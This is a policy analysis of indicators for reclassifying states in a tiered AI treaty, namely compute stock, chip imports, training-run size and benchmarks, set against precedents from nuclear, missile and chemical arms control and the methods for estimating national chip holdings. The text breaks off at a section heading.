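# Compute and capability indicators for reclassifying states in an AI treaty

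## What would an AI treaty sort states by, and how can an indicator be judged?

An AI treaty is an agreement between states on what they may do with artificial intelligence and what they owe one another when they build or run it. The only binding one is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It covers AI systems in general, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, and gives signatories no duties specific to general-purpose models. A wider agreement may follow, since the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states on 23 November 2026 to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

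An AI treaty could impose the same duties on every state, or it could sort states into tiers, with the same duties for all states in a tier and heavier duties for those able to build or run dangerous systems. The main argument for tiers is that AI resources are so unevenly spread. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) reports more than 4,400 data centres in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that training frontier models, the most advanced ones, is out of reach for states that start with little or no capability. Inspectors looking for frontier training in such a state would spend money, lose goodwill and probably find nothing.

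One argument against tiers is that a halt to dangerous AI development has to cover all countries, because otherwise the incautious ones would carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument, and its draft treaty therefore sets the same training limits for every party. But the parties do not have equal power. The United States and China are the only initial members of the governing council, and their inspectors must approve every larger training run, wherever it takes place.

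The simplest way for a treaty to sort states is to name them, but a list of names goes out of date. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines "frontier AI states" as countries that host companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models. In January 2025 that meant mainly the United States and China, but companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to reach the frontier. A treaty that named the two states without including the definition would need an amendment as soon as one of those companies succeeded, and there might be little time to make it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a state far behind the leaders that buys enough chips to catch up, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

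The alternative is reclassification, which means moving a state from one tier to another after the treaty is in force. This requires a measurable indicator and a trigger, the indicator value at which the state changes tier.

### Chips, computation and the four indicators

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is using the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both run mostly on AI chips, processors specialised for the arithmetic involved. Training computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single multiplications. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and its later GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

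FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip works. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Scher and colleagues adopt. At half that speed, one chip would need about 1,300 years to train GPT-4, and 10,000 chips would need about 47 days. Those 10,000 chips could instead spend the 47 days training a hundred small models or only running inference, so a chip count is not enough to tell how the chips were used.

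Four indicators are the main candidates. The national compute stock is the total AI chip capacity assigned to a state, measured in H100-equivalents. It shows what the state could train or run if it used all its chips. Chip imports are the capacity that enters a state from abroad in a given period, so they show how fast the stock is growing from outside but leave out chips the state makes itself. The largest training run is the most computation used to train any single model assigned to the state. Unlike the stock, it measures something a developer has already done. Benchmark scores are the results of the state's best model on standard tests, for instance of mathematics or programming. They are a capability indicator, which measures what AI systems can do. The other three are input indicators, which measure the resources used to make or run those systems.

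### When does a model or a chip belong to a state?

The word "assigned" in those definitions obscures a difficulty, and the existing drafts give little help with it because most do not classify states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most aim to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Scher and colleagues add rules for facilities, namely clusters of chips above a certain size. In a July 2026 speech published by the United Nations, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems. Belfield's proposal comes closer to sorting states, since it would bar some of them from importing advanced chips. But it separates them by whether they have a certified system of AI regulation, which a very capable state could have or lack.

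To get from a model or a data centre to a tier, a treaty needs a rule of assignment. Suppose that a developer from state A pays for a training run, that the chips stand in state B, and that a cloud company from state C owns them. Four rules are available:

| Rule | The run counts for | What would shift it to another state |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | B, where the chips stand | Renting chips somewhere else |
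| Ownership | C, home of the cloud company | Selling the chips, or holding them through a foreign subsidiary |
| Developer's nationality | A, home of the developer | Moving the headquarters, or training through a foreign subsidiary |
| Access | A, whose developer can use the chips | Ending the rental, or hiding the customer behind an intermediary |

A similar dispute arose in July 2026, when a senior White House official alleged that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). If the allegation is right, a territorial rule would assign that training to Thailand, and a rule based on the developer's nationality would assign it to China.

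This would not be an isolated case. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("Risks are rising for Chinese companies that use computing power in Southeast Asia") reports, citing people in the data-centre business, that many Chinese companies now train their models abroad and keep inference at home. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Chinese companies were looking for still more capacity outside China in November. If so, a count of the chips located in China would include much of the capacity Chinese companies use to run their models but leave out much of the capacity they use to train them.

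Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), ask separately how much AI computing capacity a country has on its territory and the nationality of the companies that own it. Location can overstate a state's actual control because control also depends on ownership and supply chains, according to *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026). American law has been moving from controlling where chips are sent towards controlling who can use them. Export rules dealt with the movement of physical chips and left most remote rental lawful, as Caijing explains. Washington then moved to restrict remote rental too, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

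The drafts are vague about which state a training run belongs to. Scher and colleagues oblige each party to stop forbidden training by "any entity within its jurisdiction", and A, B and C might all claim jurisdiction over the run in the example. Belfield refers to systems trained within a state's territory or by companies with headquarters there, which covers both A and B. The overlap does no harm in a prohibition, and may even help, because two governments then have a duty to stop the same run. It matters a good deal when assigning states to tiers, because one run could push two or three states over the trigger, or none of them if each can attribute it to another. A treaty could use separate rules for chips and models, assigning chips by territory, where inspectors can visit them, and models by the nationality of the developer.

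### Four tests and two kinds of error

Once a treaty has settled whose chips and models are whose, four tests help to compare the indicators.

Verifiability is how well a party that does not trust the state can establish the indicator's value. It has two requirements, which Finke also separates. The definition must be unambiguous, so that two honest inspectors arrive at the same figure, and the evidence must convince the other parties. The closer a state is to the trigger, the more precise the estimate must be. An estimate that could be wrong by half is good enough for a state at a tenth of the trigger, but not for one just below it.

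Manipulability is how easily a state or a company can change the indicator without a matching change in what the state can do. The reported figures are still true, as when a developer rents chips abroad and the domestic stock stays small. A false report is instead a failure of verification.

States may want to push their figures up or down. The upper tier brings burdens, since Scher and colleagues' draft would require a state to open the code and data of larger training runs to inspectors. It may also bring influence, because Scher and colleagues expect their governing council to admit further states with "specific leverage over AI development", which gives a government that wants a seat a reason to look advanced. Access to technology is another incentive. Dennis and colleagues discuss sharing computing power or AI systems with states that comply with safety rules, and Belfield counts on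 access to chips as the reason to join. A state would gain by staying in the lower tier if that tier receives shared chips, but by leaving it if only the upper tier may build large systems. Access is already a diplomatic demand. At the November summit, Xinhua reports, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that no country should be shut out of developing and using AI in the way it chooses.

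Lag is the time between a change in what a state can do and its appearance in the indicator. It runs from when the state becomes able to train or run the system in question until the treaty's administrators have a figure they accept, so it includes reporting intervals and disputes. For input indicators the lag can be negative, because chips arrive before anyone trains a model on them, whereas benchmark scores exist only once there is a model to test. Belfield and Scher and colleagues say that rules based directly on capability would be preferable, but they use computation instead because nobody can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do. Input indicators can also be late. If a data centre can be built in four months, an annual count of chips may leave out an entire facility.

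Closeness to risk is how well an indicator separates states that could cause a given harm from states that could not. The harm has to be named first, because an indicator that closely tracks one harm may have little to do with another. Finke's list of what signatories might fear ranges from engineered pandemics and autonomous AI to unemployment. Cai and Guan classify developing countries partly by measured capability, but their measure includes skills and regulatory institutions, and excellent regulators hardly make a state more dangerous.

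A trigger can put a harmless state in the upper tier (a false alarm) or leave a dangerous one in the lower tier (a miss). Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of 100 states could build a dangerous system, and that a trigger puts 14 states in the upper tier, including four of the five. That makes ten false alarms and one miss. Lowering the trigger far enough to include the fifth state might raise the false alarms to 35. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the higher trigger is better, because its total harm equals that of 30 false alarms rather than 35. If a miss does 30 times as much harm, the higher trigger's total rises to 40 and the lower trigger is better. No one knows the real ratio, and it changes with the duties imposed on the upper tier, since an unnecessary annual report burdens a state far less than an unnecessary ban on training. Moving the trigger reduces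 one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better indicator.

False alarms and misses need not be equally likely. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti's observation that failing a test for dangerous capabilities means a model is probably safe in that respect, but passing does not necessarily mean it is dangerous, since a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Using a high score on such a test as an indicator would produce more false alarms than misses. The way a treaty combines indicators also affects the balance between the two errors. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which sorts AI systems rather than states, places each system in the highest tier that any of its criteria indicates. Applying that rule to states would reduce misses but add false alarms.

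Finke's paper comes closest to providing a set of criteria, although its criteria are for choosing the condition under which parties to a cap on training computation should raise the cap. They are accuracy, verifiability, preservation of sovereignty and precedent. Accuracy covers both closeness to risk and resistance to manipulation, because an accurate condition should capture the true level of risk even when companies try to satisfy it for their own ends. Verifiability means much the same in both schemes. None of the four corresponds to lag, though Finke uses construction times to set a notice period for withdrawal. Preservation of sovereignty is how free a state remains to act on its own assessment, including whether it has a plausible way to leave the agreement, and precedent is a record of success in earlier treaties. These last two affect whether states would accept an indicator, and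 they can conflict with the others. For example, a count that required foreign inspectors in every data centre might be perfectly verifiable but unacceptable to every government.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. For reclassification, verifiability should probably rank higher. Raising a cap relaxes the rules for all parties together, whereas moving one state up a tier burdens only that state and gives it a strong reason to dispute the measurement. But conditions that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate, and none of the seven kinds Finke grades rates high on both. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but a poor guide to risk, while progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is a good guide but harder to establish beyond dispute. The grades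 are one author's judgement and concern conditions for relaxing a treaty, but tier indicators involve the same conflict, because inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can show that a model is dangerous.

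## What do nuclear, missile and chemical agreements count?

Since the 1950s, arms-control agreements have had to deal with the gap between what inspectors can count and what makes a state dangerous. Some of their rules classify states, as a tiered AI treaty would, to settle who counts as a nuclear power, whose ratification a treaty needs, or who sits on a governing body. Other rules classify materials or equipment, such as plutonium or rockets, and apply equally to every state that has them. The closest precedent for reclassification is the Small Quantities Protocol, an attachment to nuclear inspection agreements, which combines the two approaches by making the number of duties a state has depend on how much nuclear material it holds.

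| Rule | What it sorts | What it measures | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | States | A nuclear explosion before 1967 | Anyone, from a distance |
| Test ban treaty, Annex 2 | States | Reactors in two published tables | Nobody after 1996 |
| Seats on the nuclear agency's Board | States | Progress in atomic technology | The outgoing Board |
| Seats on the chemical weapons council | States | Size of the chemical industry | Regional groups of states |
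| Small Quantities Protocol | States, by their material | Weight of nuclear material, and facilities | The nuclear agency, but only under the 2005 text |
| Significant quantities | Material | Weight of plutonium or uranium | The nuclear agency's inspectors |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Equipment | Range and payload | Each exporting government |
| Chemical schedules | Chemicals and plants | Type of chemical and amount per year | The chemical weapons inspectorate |

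### Sorting states by a date, a list or a reputation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and states that promise never to acquire the weapons. Article IX (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Other governments can detect an explosion with seismometers and air samples, without sending inspectors. But this definition misses a state that builds bombs without exploding them. South Africa built six, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

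The fixed date also rules out reclassification. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998, but it could still join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, by giving up its arsenal. Changing the definition would take a majority of the parties that includes all five nuclear-weapon states, so governments worked around it. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. One argument for the fixed date is that a moving one would have rewarded every new nuclear test with legal status. An AI treaty that reclassified states would have the same problem if its upper tier brought influence.

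The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force only once the 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. Negotiators listed the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had participated in its 1996 session and appeared in either of two tables published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one of power reactors and one of research reactors. This method was quick and hard to dispute, but it gave each of the 44 a veto over entry into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and the United States and China signed without ratifying. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which left the treaty nine ratifications short. The list is also out of date. The United Arab Emirates started its first power reactor in 2020 and is not on it.

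The IAEA is one of two organisations that give states influence according to their technical level. Its statute requires the outgoing Board of Governors to reserve seats for the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and for the most advanced member of any region not represented among the ten. The statute doesn't say how to measure advancement, so the Board decides which members qualify. India has held one of these seats since 1957, so it counts as one of the most advanced states under the statute, although it is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition.

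The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is somewhat more specific. As a rule, 16 of the 41 seats on its Executive Council go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, judged by "internationally reported and published data". The convention does not specify which data, and the regional groups may also consider other factors. States can accept this vagueness because a council seat lasts two years and burdens nobody. But a government facing intrusive inspections because others thought it "most advanced" would want a number it could contest.

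### Counting nuclear material

The IAEA uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays out of weapons. Safeguards are based on "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a bomb. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium it depends on enrichment, the share that is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is at least 20% enriched, and 75 kg if it is less enriched. These amounts determine how small a loss inspectors should be able to detect, but they do not sort states into classes.

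Inspectors can weigh material, analyse samples and compare the results with the operator's records. The system failed where there were no records to check. Iraq had a safeguards agreement but ran a secret enrichment programme, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to safeguards agreements that gives it more information and access to more places.

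### The Small Quantities Protocol

The NPT requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Most of the resulting paperwork would be unnecessary for a state whose only uranium is the shielding in a hospital's radiotherapy machine, so the IAEA has offered such states a Small Quantities Protocol since 1971 (IAEA, 2011). The protocol suspends most of the detailed procedures, but the state must still keep its material out of weapons, run a national accounting system and report imports and exports. In June 2025, 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in operation, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

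A state loses these reduced duties when it exceeds any of four limits, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013) sets out:

- 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium combined
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium, including depleted uranium with more than 0.5% uranium-235
- 20 tonnes of uranium depleted further than that
- 20 tonnes of thorium

The first limit weights material by its usefulness for a bomb, much as H100-equivalents weight chips by speed. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium with an enrichment *e* of 20% or more counts as its weight times *e*, and below 20% as its weight times 5*e*². At 4%, a typical level for reactor fuel, the factor is 5 × 0.04² = 0.008, so a state could hold 125 kg before reaching the limit. At 90% it could hold only 1.1 kg. The limit for plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity, which leaves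 time to react. The limit for natural uranium is a full significant quantity, but natural uranium needs much more processing before it can be used in a weapon.

Under the original text, the protocol also lapses when the state has nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor or enrichment plant. A subcritical assembly, a teaching device that cannot sustain a chain reaction, does not count as a facility, so a state can use one to train its first reactor physicists without changing its status.

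Reclassification is automatic and needs no board vote. The suspended duties resume even if the state refuses to cancel the protocol. But the protocol's original text also suspended verification, so the state did not have to give the IAEA an initial report of its material, and the agency could not inspect to find out whether the state was still under the limits. In practice, reclassification depended on the state announcing that it had exceeded the limits.

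In 2005 the Board revised the standard text. States that adopt the new version file an initial report and accept some inspections. They also lose the protocol as soon as they decide to build a facility, which makes the lag negative because that decision comes years before the fuel arrives. But the Board could not impose the revision, because each state had to agree to it in an exchange of letters. Twenty years later 13 states still had the original text. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about whether such states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. In its summary for 2024, the IAEA reported conclusions on 175 of 190 states, and the other 15 all had the original text.

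### Saudi Arabia's reclassification

Saudi Arabia shows how much depends on which event a treaty uses as its trigger. The IAEA's Board approved the country's safeguards agreement and protocol on 16 June 2005, three months before it revised the standard text. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) shows that both entered into force in January 2009 with the old wording. VOA's *Saudi Arabia, IAEA Reach Agreement Limiting Nuclear Inspections* reports that Western governments had lobbied against the protocol, but the IAEA held that the kingdom qualified. Because eligibility depends on kilograms of material and not on a state's intentions, the rule protects states from arbitrary treatment, but it also left the lobbying governments with no criterion to appeal to.

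In 2018 Saudi Arabia began building a small research reactor in Riyadh. The decision to build it would have ended the protocol under the revised text, whereas an empty reactor did not end it under the old one. Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023) reported that the reduced duties still applied in September 2023, when the building was nearly complete.

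Saudi Arabia moved itself into the upper class without ever crossing the trigger. Its energy minister announced in September 2023 that it would give up the protocol, and it submitted the request in July 2024, before the reactor had started, according to VOA. The change took effect on 31 December 2024, according to the IAEA's notice (2024), which has the same title as the 2009 agreement. The trigger probably still had some influence, since loading fuel would have ended the protocol anyway and the country would have had to give six months' notice.

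The move gave the IAEA ordinary inspections of declared sites, without the Additional Protocol, and there is already a dispute about whether that is enough. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on nuclear cooperation that would let the kingdom enrich uranium. *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said a separate agreement would give his inspectors extra powers over enrichment and similar activities. In November, before US lawmakers had approved the deal, he called the inspection terms "very satisfactory", according to *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (Murphy, 2026). Inspectors could arrive with two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection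 gaps* points out. The limits in the small quantities protocol cannot help settle the dispute, because a state with one research reactor and a state with an enrichment plant are both above them. An AI treaty with a single trigger would likewise fail to register anything that happened after a state crossed it.

For states above the limits, the IAEA uses a finer measure that comes close to a capability indicator. Its analysts list the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They call a route near term if it would take up to two years, medium term if it would take two to five, and long term if it would take longer. The shorter the route and the more sensitive the material, the more often and intensively the IAEA checks. To keep the estimates consistent, experts from member states helped to define a model secret plant with standard processing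 times. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the current method to 45 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol and a clean record. The estimates rest on judgement, but they only direct the agency's effort and don't change any state's legal duties. That may be why governments accept a measure that relies much more on judgement than the one in the protocol.

### Missiles: what a rocket could do

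The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 understanding among exporting governments, sorts equipment into categories. The strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, and members have agreed to refuse nearly all exports of these. The founders took 500 kg as the approximate weight of a simple nuclear warhead.

The two numbers are linked. A rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed *u* gains *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁) in speed, where *m*₀ is its mass with full tanks and *m*₁ its mass with empty ones. A lighter warhead raises this ratio and so the final speed, and range grows roughly with the square of that speed.

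A hypothetical missile has 4,000 kg of propellant, 1,000 kg of structure and an exhaust speed of 2,300 m/s, and loses 1,000 m/s to gravity and air resistance. With an 800 kg warhead, it reaches about 1,690 m/s and flies about 290 km. With a 500 kg warhead, it reaches about 1,990 m/s and flies about 400 km. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise "290 km with 800 kg" for this missile, even though it is well over the threshold. Iraq traded warhead weight for range in the 1980s. It roughly halved the one-tonne warhead of the Soviet Scud-B, lengthened the fuel tanks, and increased the range from 300 km to about 600 km.

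For this reason the regime's technical annex goes by assessed capability. Range means the greatest distance the design allows, with full tanks and the most favourable trajectory, whatever operating restrictions the seller promises. Governments must also consider how far a buyer could trade payload for range. Declared figures can be quite uninformative. India and Russia advertised their BrahMos cruise missile at 290 km until India joined the regime in June 2016, and in March 2017 India tested a version that could fly more than 400 km. (Its warhead is too light for the strictest category, but a weaker set of controls begins at 300 km with any payload.)

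The Missile Technology Control Regime has no inspectors. Each government assesses its own exports, and allies can disagree, as they did in the late 1990s when the United States objected to a British and French sale of Black Shaheen cruise missiles to the United Arab Emirates. North Korea is not a member and sold missiles to several countries. The threshold also wrongly flags large surveillance drones, because they can carry 500 kg over 300 km. In 2020 the United States decided to treat drones slower than 800 km/h as if they fell in the less strictly controlled category, without waiting for the other members to agree.

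### Chemicals: lists and tonnages

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical intended as a weapon, in any amount. Its three schedules, or lists of chemicals, mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. Schedule 1 contains agents with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as research and protection. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and states must declare plants above a threshold of 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year. Routine inspections start at ten times the declaration threshold for Schedule 2 and at 200 tonnes a year for Schedule 3.

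Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can check these figures at the plant. Outside Schedule 1, however, the thresholds apply to individual plants or sites, so production spread over many small ones can stay below them. Any party can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

The lists themselves had gaps. Chlorine is on no schedule because water treatment and industry use huge amounts of it. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces dropped it on the town of Douma in 2018. The attack was still illegal, but declarations of scheduled chemicals would have given no warning of it. The Novichok nerve agents, developed by Soviet chemists decades earlier, were also missing when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The parties added them in November 2019, and the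 change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack, though that is fast for arms control. The convention has a simplified procedure for technical annexes, under which a change that the Executive Council recommends binds all parties unless one of them objects within 90 days. If one does, the full conference of parties decides.

### Is compute like fissile material?

Proposals to count chips or training computation often borrow from the nuclear rules, and the comparison has some merit. Belfield bases it on how visible, countable and concentrated the inputs to frontier AI are. The AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

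Nuclear limits get their authority from physics, which is where the comparison with AI is weakest. If a piece of plutonium is too small, so many neutrons escape through its surface that the chain reaction dies out. Skilled designers can use less plutonium by compressing it and surrounding it with a reflector. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that an advanced state could build a one-kiloton weapon with about 1 kg, an eighth of the IAEA's significant quantity. So even the significant quantity partly reflects an assumption about skill. But skill can't reduce the amount needed below a physical minimum, which doesn't change over time.

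Computation has no known minimum of this kind, and the amount needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms and data improve. Finke therefore expects AI to keep advancing even under a cap on training computation. Scher and colleagues' draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but they expect models trained at that limit to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time a treaty takes effect. Partly for this reason, the draft also restricts research into algorithms. Belfield concedes that large algorithmic improvements, or advances in training across scattered sites, would make his proposals much less compelling.

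The safeguards system has a small version of the same problem. The IAEA guide warns that new technology may make previously unsuitable uranium concentrate suitable for fuel or enrichment. A state could then exceed the protocol's limits without acquiring more material. Such changes are rare for nuclear material but would be routine for compute.

A state with few chips can make up the shortage by running them for longer, but a state with half the plutonium for a bomb cannot make up its shortage by waiting. The GPT-4 run that would take 10,000 chips about 47 days would take 1,000 chips about 470 days, if the smaller cluster had enough memory and worked as efficiently. A limit on chips therefore slows a state down but does not set a minimum for what it needs. Inspectors can also detect traces of nuclear material by wiping a surface with a cotton cloth and sending the cloth to a laboratory, but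 calculations leave no such residue on a chip.

A compute trigger could still be useful, but it would need regular revision, and the nuclear agreements are a poor model for that. The NPT's cutoff date has never changed, and the revision of the Small Quantities Protocol is still incomplete after two decades because each state had to consent separately. The chemical convention's procedure for changing its annexes would suit a compute trigger better, provided the treaty put the threshold in an annex from the start. The missile regime is the better guide to what the threshold should measure. A similar approach for AI would estimate the most capable model a state could train on its chips with the best known methods, whatever training runs it has declared. This estimate would track the risk more closely than a chip count, but a state that disliked the result would have more to dispute.

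## Can a state's stock of AI chips be counted?

A state's AI chips come from several makers and generations, so counting them requires a common unit. The national compute stock *C* is a sum over chip types:

*C* = Σ *nᵢ* × *pᵢ* / *p*₀

Here *nᵢ* is the number of chips of type *i* assigned to the state, *pᵢ* is that type's peak speed, and *p*₀ is the peak speed of an H100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing capacity, uses this method. In an example from its *FAQ*, Google's TPUv7 chip has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100. A state with 50,000 H100s and 20,000 TPUv7s would have a stock of 50,000 + 20,000 × 2.3 = 96,000 H100-equivalents.

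Comparing chips by speed leaves some room for dispute. Epoch AI compares them in an 8-bit number format, in which the H100 is twice as fast as in the 16-bit format that Scher and colleagues chose for their draft treaty. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no faster 8-bit mode would count as one H100-equivalent at 16 bits and half of one at 8 bits. Peak speed can also overstate a chip's performance. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect how they perform in practice. A treaty could publish a table that gives each chip type a weight, much as the Small Quantities Protocol has weights for enriched uranium, but someone would have to keep adding new chips to it.

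### Hosting, owning and using

A state's chip count depends on whether chips are assigned by location, ownership or use. Suppose a state hosts 200,000 H100-equivalents. Its own companies own and use 50,000 of them, and a foreign cloud company owns the other 150,000 and rents them to foreign customers. The state's developers also rent another 60,000 chips located abroad. Its stock is 200,000 by location, 50,000 by ownership and 110,000 by use. If the trigger were 100,000, the state would be in the upper tier by location or use, but in the lower tier by ownership.

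Foreign control of this kind seems to be common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. Few projects disclose their chips, so the study used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American-operated share of investment was 56%. Projects operated by companies from the host country accounted for 11% of the total investment value.

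The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36%, so the true domestic share could be anywhere from 11%, if none of those operators were domestic, to 47%, if all of them were. The sample may also over-represent publicised deals with large foreign companies, because the standard search was for "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with such companies. The sample ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current building boom.

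An operator's home government may have legal power over a data centre abroad. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. But Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments can claim jurisdiction over the same site, and that a claim does not give a government control of it. The host government can still cut the power or seize the chips. This is one argument for counting chips by location even when a foreign company runs them.

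Counting the chips that a state's developers use would come closest to measuring what they can do, but it is the hardest rule to verify. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million (90% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.72 million), although both companies own very little hardware. They rent mostly from other American companies, so counting by use instead of ownership would hardly change the US total. The choice matters for China, because Epoch AI's ownership figures for the country leave out chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

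### Estimates from sales and company accounts

Most chip makers do not publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales divides Nvidia's quarterly revenue among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price. The estimated price of an H100 in 2024 ranges from $25,000 to $32,000, so $10 billion of H100 sales could mean about 310,000 to 400,000 chips.

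Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too low. This is good accuracy for a world total, but it does not show how well the method works for individual states.

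Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership assigns chips to owners using Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. The results are most informative about a few very large companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. The category "Other" combines smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and many of the projects backed by governments outside the United States. The ownership data also do not show which country the chips are in. The method therefore works best for the United States, whose tier nobody would dispute, and worst for middle-ranking states that might be close to a trigger.

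*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to examine how much of the world's AI hardware an agreement could account for. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but the facilities it had catalogued housed only 15%. The "chips" are probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI describes Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as about a quarter of the world total.

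Of the 4.5 million without a named company, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known. A treaty that sorts states by ownership needs only the owner's nationality, so it could count the Chinese-owned chips as traced, which would raise the traced share from 78% to 83%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

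The 15% figure is out of date. It probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which counted about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites, out of roughly 15 million delivered by then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the database's coverage at 44% of the world's AI capacity in September 2026, across 86 sites. The database had grown to 99 sites by late November, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres put coverage at only 46% by 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, presumably because the world total was growing too. Most of the sites are in the United States, and coverage of other countries is probably lower.

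### From a satellite image to a chip count

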